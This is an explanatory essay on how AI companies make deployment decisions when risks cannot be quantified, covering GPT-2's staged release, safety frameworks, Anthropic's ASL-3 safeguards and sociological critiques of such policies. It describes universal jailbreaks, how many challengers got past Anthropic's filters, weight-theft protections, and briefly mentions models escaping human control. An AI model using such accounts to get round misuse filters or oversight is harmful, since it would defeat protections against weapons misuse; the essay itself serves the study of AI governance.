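# How organizations decide whether to deploy AI when the risk cannot be quantified

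## What a deployment decision is, and how anyone outside can study one

A deployment decision is the choice of whether, when and how fully to put an AI system into use. Companies, hospitals and government agencies make such decisions routinely. They often have to decide when they can list the ways a system might do serious harm but cannot defensibly estimate how likely that harm is.

OpenAI faced this kind of choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English. It withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing among the dangers, and says the company was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

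OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The February version had 117 million, the May version 345 million and the August version 774 million. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models with partners in AI and security research. The gaps between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits before the next one, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process.

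By November, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, which was already public and half the size. OpenAI took that small difference as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. None of these findings gives a probability of serious harm, and the credibility scores cover only the last step of the release, from the August model to the full one. Other developers had also released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it kept to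 its timetable to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

People have argued about the episode ever since. Within weeks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up. Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI seemed to side with the sceptics when its *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" that came from the old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that March that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, disputed this account. He said that no part of the decision had rested on expecting a sudden jump. He also saw a burden of proof taking shape in which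 "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

Brundage seems to be right about the motive. The 2019 announcement is about spam and disinformation and doesn't mention a leap to human-level AI. It calls the decision an experiment and predicts that such concerns will grow, so OpenAI was partly rehearsing for stronger systems, but a rehearsal makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual. It is harder to judge whether the caution was excessive, because the absence of visible misuse in November 2019 is equally what one would expect if GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, if the staged release had worked, or if the misuse happened where OpenAI could not look.

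### Between release and refusal

A deployment decision can fall between "go" and "no-go". For nine months, GPT-2 was neither fully released nor fully withheld. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. The first is fully closed, where even most of the developer's staff may not know the system exists. The next four are staged release, hosted access (people use the model through a website or app), access through a programming interface, and downloadable models. The last is fully open, where the developer also publishes components such as the training data. Each move towards openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit the system and harder for the developer to control its use.

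Some of these moves are also irreversible. A company cannot recall a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone with enough hardware run the model, once others have copies. It can only cut off customers who use the model on its own servers. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

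Five outcomes are enough for studying decisions, as opposed to levels of access: full release, limited release (selected users only, or some abilities switched off), delay, internal deployment only, and cancellation. A single case can combine several. Microsoft delayed and then limited the release of software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. In Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report, the company's chief responsible AI officer described how an internal panel debated the software. The debate took more than two years, and the product came out in February 2021 on the conditions that Microsoft verify the consent of the person whose voice it was and that specially trained staff approve each purchase. Google's cloud division refused one client and delayed a whole type of product for an unknown period. In October 2020, a committee of about 20 people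 voted unanimously against building a credit-scoring system for a financial firm because it believed the system would learn from discriminatory past lending. The committee then barred all deals of that type until someone resolved the problem, and told the sales team that the division hoped to build credit products someday.

Internal deployment is easily mistaken for no deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. A laboratory that announces it will not release a model may still have its own engineers using it every day to write code or help build the next model. Stix and colleagues argue that commercial advantage will push companies to keep some of their strongest systems internal, possibly permanently. They also acknowledge a large gap in public information about how companies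 use such systems now.

### Risk that nobody can measure

The distinction underlying this subject comes from the economist Frank Knight, who used "risk" only where the probability can be measured and "uncertainty" where it cannot. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) gave the bursting of bottles in champagne production as an example of risk. No producer knows which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. His example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer can calculate some of the factors, but his situation is too unlike any other for him to estimate his probability of being wrong from past cases. Writing about AI uses "risk" for both, so "unquantifiable risk" here means a possible harm for which nobody can give a well-founded probability, because there is too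 little data or too little understanding.

Knight thought people facing uncertainty still use numbers. A manufacturer forms an estimate and a sense of how far to trust it, which he may express as a fraction. That fraction looks just like the share of champagne bottles that burst, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability, because it isn't based on a group of similar cases. An expert's 2% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same kind of number. It can still be useful, but nobody can check it the way an insurer checks a fire rate.

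The difference is also one of degree. Nothing is entirely unique, and one can always find comparable cases by defining "comparable" loosely enough. As a fleet of self-driving cars builds up a record of miles and crashes, some of its hazards move closer to Knight's "risk". A model with an ability that no earlier model had starts with hardly any record.

A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome whose harm would be very large. The name refers to the thin far end of a probability curve. Tail risks overlap with unquantifiable risks, but some can be quantified. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the probability of rare accidents, often from the failure rates of components. Some harms that nobody can quantify, such as the spread of machine-written spam, need not be rare or catastrophic. The hard cases for deployment are harms that would be very large and seem unlikely, but have no record from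 which to estimate their probability. Insurance works by pooling many similar losses, so it is little help against a loss too large for the pool to cover.

### What a safety framework contains

Since 2023, AI companies have responded mainly with safety frameworks, which are written policies linking what a model can do to the protections it needs. The parts of a framework come in a fairly standard order, shown below using the example of biological weapons. The details come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organization that helped devise such policies, and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

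1. The developer describes a threat: who might cause a catastrophe, and by what steps the model could help. Here it is a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger protections become due. OpenAI puts its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to such a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021.
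3. It evaluates the model against the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a set of biology questions. A finding that the model falls short of the threshold is a rule-out.
4. If the company cannot rule the ability out, it adds safeguards. Some limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse or restricting who has access, and others protect the weights from theft.
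5. It assesses the residual risk, meaning whatever remains once the safeguards are in place.
6. Someone decides whether to deploy.

The early steps can produce test scores, but the later ones rely on qualitative judgments. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. None of these phrases specifies how much risk is too much. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this is because estimates of extreme AI risk are mostly qualitative. Where companies do use numbers, the Forum says, these often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data, which makes them estimates in Knight's sense.

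Companies also differ on what to compare the risk with. They can use a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, or measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a world that already contains rivals' models. A company that keeps a fixed baseline may restrain itself while others do not. If every company counts only its own small addition, the total risk can rise without any company exceeding its risk threshold, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

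The frameworks spread quickly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, but only nine state conditions for halting a deployment. By then, governments had begun to make the practice mandatory. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws.

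### What outsiders can see

A company's published framework describes how it intends to decide, but an outsider needs other sources to find out how it did decide, and each of those is biased in its own way.

Company documents are the most plentiful source of evidence. They include system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that laboratories publish with their models. The company chooses what goes into these documents and usually writes them after it has made its decision. Their dates also matter. For example, OpenAI's February 2019 post is better evidence of why it withheld GPT-2 than the account it gave six years later, when it had a different policy to defend.

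Accident investigators and courts can obtain documents and testimony that no company would volunteer. But they mostly come in after something has gone wrong or someone has sued, so they reveal far more about failures and disputes than about ordinary good decisions, and the parties to a lawsuit pick the facts that help them. Leaks and accounts from former employees are also skewed toward failures, since people rarely leak to report that a review went smoothly. Nolan cites about six people familiar with one of OpenAI's safety teams, who told *Fortune* in 2024 that the company never gave the team the computing power it had promised. An outsider could hardly have learned this any other way, and cannot check it against the company's internal records.

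Surveys reach people who would never leak or testify, but often record opinions. Solaiman mentions one in which about half of language-processing researchers said developers are responsible for misuse of the systems they release. That result doesn't show what the same researchers would do with a launch date approaching.

Interviews bring the researcher closest to the reasoning behind a decision, but the people interviewed choose which decisions to discuss. The decisions at Google and Microsoft became public because executives in charge of AI ethics chose to tell Reuters about them. IBM's refusal to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic became public the same way. All three companies had an interest in showing that their review panels could reject proposals. The Euronews report does not give the number of proposals the panels approved, so readers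 cannot tell whether vetoes were common or rare. IBM also announced, six months after its refusal, that it was leaving the face-recognition business altogether, so its board may have turned down work that the company was already losing interest in.

The record is therefore lopsided. GPT-2 is famous because OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. A project that a laboratory drops without an announcement leaves no trace, and a routine approval after a short meeting mostly leaves none either. Even a visible pattern can be hard to interpret. Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2 than before, and that large companies were the most closed. Either fear of misuse or a wish to keep a valuable product away from competitors would explain that pattern.

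The evidence does not settle what happens at the moment of decision, and informed people disagree about it. Some think that written frameworks change the decision, because a company that has publicly named a threshold has more to lose by ignoring it. Others think that frameworks mostly record decisions made on other grounds, such as competition, revenue or a chief executive's convictions. A third view is that when nobody can measure the risk, identifiable people should make the judgement and be accountable for it, and a formal procedure can at best support them. Choosing among these views depends on four questions: who decides, what evidence counts, how decision-makers discount unlikely catastrophes, and whether formal procedures change the outcome.

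## The view that written frameworks change what gets released

Safety frameworks started as a way around a disagreement in 2023 between people who wanted a moratorium on building more powerful AI and people who thought it was too early to worry. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a company carry on until tests found a specified dangerous ability, and promise to stop at that point unless its protections were good enough. People who expected that ability soon would expect the promise to take effect soon, while those who never expected it would expect companies to pay for some testing and do little else.

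Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, made a fuller case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thought such commitments would help companies plan. A company that expects to build a model with a given ability in two years can work out which protections it will need by then and hire people to build them. Companies would also test rules that governments could later adopt and enforce.

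Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would be enough. METR even suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The view is therefore mostly that a company with a written threshold will have better protections ready when a dangerous model arrives than it would have had without one. It is harder to say whether the company would give up a valuable model altogether.

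### From threshold to release

The company sets the threshold before anyone knows which model will reach it or how much money that model could make. Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of an AI that can coach a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The AI crosses the threshold if its help would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses a vaguer threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

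Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran full tests when a model's effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) reached four times that of the last model fully tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The company promised to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if staff could not show that it was well short. Doubt about the model was therefore enough to trigger stronger protections, and nobody had to estimate the probability of an attack.

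Supporters of safety cases want to apply the same burden of proof to the protections. A safety case requires the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writing the argument down shows which evidence each claim depends on, so a reviewer can look for weak claims. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to document their safeguards in ways inspired by safety cases in other industries.

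Anthropic named the protections required at its weapons threshold AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, loosely after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 required deployment safeguards that would hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security measures to protect the model's weights from thieves such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can order a full assessment of any model, receives anonymous reports of breaches, and must review the case for the safeguards before the company deploys a significantly new model. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that staff should expect a missed safety deadline to affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time. He said that several teams had already had to hire much faster to have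 a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

The last part of the mechanism is the embarrassment a company would face if it released a model without a protection it had publicly called necessary. Even small failings can appear in the public record. For example, Anthropic (2026) still lists a round of 2024 tests that finished three days late in its public log of changes to the policy.

### The ASL-3 activation

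Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had judged its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the weapons threshold, but had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It decided to protect its next model more strongly whether or not tests had shown a need. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3.

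The main new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material in real time. Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, generated examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

The filters were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question on a subject. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic believed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a trick that worked only once would be of limited use. The company also offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, ran slower monitoring behind the filters, and exempted some vetted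 customers from the filters.

The policy required Anthropic to assess whether its safeguards were enough, and the company published a redacted version of the assessment as the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the risk "cannot be quantified" from solid real-world statistics. It therefore interpreted the standard qualitatively, as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in their way. It also acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible.

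Some of the evidence was numerical. Anthropic had publicly challenged people to get a model guarded by earlier filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. The filters used with Opus 4 were smaller models designed to block fewer innocent requests, so the result applies to them only in part. Testers had also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks in the newer system, and Anthropic said it had fixes for them.

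Anthropic forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is an estimate of how often people might be able to bypass the safeguards, but how many of them would try to build a weapon remains a guess.

This is a lower bar than the one Anthropic first announced. Amodei said in 2023 that a deployed ASL-3 model must never give out such information, even to world experts trying to extract it. When Anthropic (2023) introduced the policy, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk under expert attack. By 2025, the standard had loosened from "never" to "rarely". The safeguards had still improved greatly, since almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks when Anthropic made the commitment.

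### The work inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the policy caused this work comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026 he wrote that the company would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like the RSP. He said researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to solve the problem.

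Once the filters existed, engineers still had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and adapt the systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide on requests for exemptions. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

The people involved had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some of them would have prioritized preventing jailbreaks, and the models would have stayed easy to jailbreak because so many things had to go right. The RSP gave everyone the same stated goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it got.

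Karnofsky calls the effect on information security mixed. He thinks it was good that the policy helped Anthropic build up its security work. In its report on activating the standard, Anthropic said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the 5–10% range anticipated in the standard. But much of the effort went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. A model's weights make a very large file, so a low enough limit would make them hard to steal unnoticed. Anthropic called these limits a "forcing function" because it had to learn how data was leaving its systems to build them. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they took attention from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

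Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others interpreted it as a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new data limits. Anthropic settled this in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

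### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be both. The security standard could be read in two ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other ambitious but out of reach. The next level up, ASL-4, was generally understood to mean protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without halting or drastically slowing development.

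Preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the earlier work. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to find that models fell below the higher thresholds, because the opposite finding would have harmed the company so much. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but people have a reason to avoid a finding that would trigger a requirement nobody can meet.

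He traces the problem to how he and others chose the targets: they asked what would make the risk low, and assumed that companies would object to any target they couldn't meet. He now also thinks that the threat of a halt had little effect, and that people cooperated because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause, relies on this kind of pressure. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

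Early results under the new approach are hard to judge. Within six weeks of the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals, launching a set of long-shot research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were clearly achievable, but starting projects and writing a report are weak evidence of ambition.

The ASL-3 safeguards report had a more lasting effect. Staff had to collect information from across the company to write it, and Karnofsky says the process showed them where their weaknesses were. Anthropic also committed to reassessing the report's argument at least once a year, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and act on any change that could materially weaken it. When someone later proposed exempting a customer or altering the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change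 in the next update. Karnofsky found that this discouraged changes that would raise risk, though it didn't forbid any particular one. The effect is modest, but it applies to small decisions after launch, which could otherwise gradually weaken the safeguards.

### How far to trust the witness

Karnofsky helped design the idea he is assessing and worked on Anthropic's RSP. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP, either. The company might have built strong filters anyway, from fear of a scandal or new laws, or because many of its staff care about safety.

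One reply is that his account is critical. He reports confusion, misdirected effort and pressure on the company's judgement, and he doubts whether his main success story was worth it. This makes him more credible only up to a point, because he was also the leading advocate of the 2026 rewrite, and an account in which achievable goals worked and unachievable ones did harm supports the change he wanted.

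The documents support this view better. Amodei described hiring for ASL-3 in 2023, and in October 2024 Anthropic published plans for filters, slower monitoring, a rapid response to jailbreaks and special access for trusted users. All four measures appeared in May 2025, so the plan came before the model that needed it. The filters' narrow focus on biological weapons also fits the policy, since a company mainly worried about embarrassing answers would probably have covered more subjects. But fear of a single terrible scandal could also have led Anthropic to start there, so the narrow focus is suggestive evidence at best.

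In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critic who did not expect Anthropic to pause until its safeguards were sufficient still credited the RSP as a likely catalyst for the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is some evidence that the RSP affected other companies' policies, but it does not show that the RSP changed what they released.

### What this view predicts

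If written frameworks change decisions, companies should start work on protections before the models that need them exist, and make them strongest against the dangers the framework names. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework provides a fairly clear test, because it set a threshold and required safeguards for biological weapons but promised only continuing assessment for cyberattacks. If the view is right, protection against cyber misuse should have come later or been weaker, even if staff were equally worried about it.

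If frameworks change what gets released, a company should also delay a model or limit who can use it when it can't rule out a dangerous ability and its safeguards aren't ready. If the safeguards always turn out to be sufficient by the planned launch date, the framework may have improved the preparation, but there would be little sign that it changed the decision to release.

Karnofsky's version adds that when a target is beyond a company's reach, the company will strain its reading of the rules or amend them as models get close. This makes the view harder to refute, because a supporter can credit the framework with every success and blame every failure on an unachievable target. A fair test requires judging which targets are achievable before seeing the results. Karnofsky reports one such judgment. He says that even when he first promoted these policies, he thought companies could not secure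 their weights against states if powerful AI arrived soon.

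## The view that frameworks mostly record decisions made on other grounds

A company can complete every step in its safety framework and still decide on other grounds. Its leaders may decide to release a model because a rival is about to launch, the company needs the revenue, or they trust the model. Staff then write up the decision in the framework's terms. Sociologists have described similar patterns in schools, hospitals and oil companies, and their research gives reason to expect this even when everyone is honest.

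### No Smoking signs, audits and oil spills

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of their rules because courts, investors and the public expect them, whether or not the rules improve the work. A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Applying every such rule strictly would interfere with the work, so organizations let daily practice differ from formal procedure, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

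In another of their examples, which is closer to risk assessment, companies hire economists to produce statistical analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and a manager whose plan fails can point to them as proof that he decided prudently.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge results. A car, for example, is easier to inspect than a school's graduates. An AI laboratory's customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but nobody can readily measure how much the model adds to the chance of a biological attack. Safety procedures should therefore be easier to decouple than engineering.

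Auditors are supposed to notice when a framework only records a decision made on other grounds. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that the demand for audits had outgrown what auditors could establish, and that audits impose their own values on the organizations they examine. His examples include British hospitals and universities. An auditor who cannot directly judge medicine or teaching checks the paperwork instead, and staff learn to produce good paperwork.

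In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage, such as nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents", which have no chance of working but reassure people that someone is in control.

Clarke's original case was the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the oil companies' joint pipeline operator, had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) found that the plan assumed calm seas, light winds, flawless communication and perfect coordination between agencies. Under the plan, floating barriers and skimmers would reach the ship within five hours, and crews would eventually recover 65% of the oil.

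Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles per hour kept boats and aircraft away from the tanker.

State regulators had insisted that Alyeska plan for a large spill, and they approved its plan. As Clarke later explained in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a cleanup can succeed, and applied them to a huge one. Guillén (2001), reviewing *Mission Improbable*, thought its key contribution was showing how such plans turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. In Knight's terms, the planners treated an event with no useful record as if it belonged to a familiar class.

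### Who interprets the framework

An AI company sets the thresholds that bind it, chooses the tests, interprets the results and can amend the framework. This can leave the company a lot of freedom, as OpenAI's April 2025 framework shows.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not define some of its key terms. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could be compatible with any level of danger. The biology threshold does not specify whether a model must help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards it would require for models at "Critical", the highest level.

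OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each clause of the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. It finds that leadership appoints the members and chair of the internal Safety Advisory Group, may reject the group's advice, and may decide without consulting it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

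Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requires no evaluation of any risk, partly because it is only a PDF file. That argument is too broad, since it would apply to any written policy. They also find that OpenAI does not prioritize 21 of 24 categories of AI risk for evaluation, but those 21 include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a framework for sudden catastrophes was never meant to cover. Their findings about who makes the decision are more important, because a chief executive could launch a model against the advisory group's advice without breaking a rule.

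### The December 2025 scores

OpenAI's framework is fairly typical in this respect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organization SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will".

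Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard only partly explains the low scores.

The companies were especially vague about the points at which a framework could stop a launch. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No company scored above 50% on promises to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk against competitors' models, which makes a gradual rise in risk more likely.

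Power's problem applies even to the stronger commitments to auditing. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff wrote the required report on safeguards without judging whether the safeguards worked.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while the study was under way. Many of the changes made the commitments weaker or less specific:

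| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Commits to external testing of safeguards | "May" show outside testers unredacted documents |
| xAI, law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
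| Google DeepMind, internal review | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, rivals' models | No provision | Can use the small risk added beyond rivals' models to justify deployment |

xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. It did so in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, a model whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The earlier text was only a draft, so xAI broke no final commitment, but the episode is what one would expect if a company fits its rules to its products.

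Stelling and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, or discover that an early commitment was a mistake. But xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for their changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were correcting mistakes or backing away from their commitments. By contrast, Anthropic published extensive reasons in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

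The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could earn high marks for a badly designed process or one it never follows. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and expected low scores in such a young field. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

### Vague wording and actual constraint

A company can apply a loose standard strictly, so vague wording does not prove that its leaders do as they please. Courts have long decided cases on words like "reasonable", although judges, unlike company leaders, have no stake in the outcome. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions. Six of those scored 75%, with clear criteria for who decides and on what basis. These scores are evidence of procedure, but a clear procedure can still leave an executive free to choose.

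Ignorance explains the companies' low scores on analysing risk better than their low scores on governance. The best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 39% on analysing risk, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to write a measurable limit on the risk of an AI-assisted attack. But banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. Combined best practice on governance would score 75%, yet the median company scored 20%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Some of those seven may have auditors they don't mention, but any that have none have chosen to do without a check that other industries know how to run.

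Meyer and Rowan did not regard ceremony as fraud. They thought that people who publicly commit to a formal structure also work behind the scenes to make it succeed and to avoid embarrassment, and that this might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safeguards report fits this view. A document that a company writes partly for show can therefore still change behaviour if somebody expects to answer for it.

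Fantasy documents can also do harm. Guillén complained that Clarke never quite decided whether they have no effect or make disasters more likely by making people who believe in them less vigilant. Guillén suspected the latter. But Clarke also described disasters in which realistic planning had reduced the damage, so he was not arguing against all planning.

Whether a framework resembles Alyeska's plan depends largely on how far its measures can meet a realistic test. Misuse filters can, as Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge showed. Measures against a model that escapes human control are much closer to fantasy. The median company scored 6% on them, and the companies that addressed the problem mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do.

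### What would count against the view

Supporters of this view can explain away almost any decision, since a company that delays a model for safety may also profit from looking careful. The view is therefore worth testing only if some evidence could count against it. Strong counterevidence would be companies repeatedly giving up revenue because a model had crossed a threshold, when their leaders wanted to launch and no scandal, regulator or technical fault stood in the way. The best way to check would be to compare launch plans from before and after the test results. Comparing companies would also help. If two companies had similar models and similar worries but different thresholds, and each built protections to match its own thresholds, the thresholds probably made a difference.

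The timing of amendments is weaker evidence. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. This fits the view that companies adjust rules to suit decisions, but Karnofsky would expect companies to make such changes whenever they can't meet a target, and a company learns most about a rule when it first has to use it. It would be more informative to know whether companies also tighten their rules when doing so is expensive.

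The Claude Opus 4 case counts against an extreme version of the view, that frameworks change nothing. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asking whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from test results to release. He singles out the Opus 4 case because Anthropic made its uncertainty part of the decision. But Anthropic still released the model, so the case is better evidence that frameworks affect protections than that they affect whether a company launches. Samadi also worked only from published documents, which can show that a company's stated reasons are coherent but not that those reasons drove the decision. The same is true of the economic analyses in Meyer and Rowan's example.

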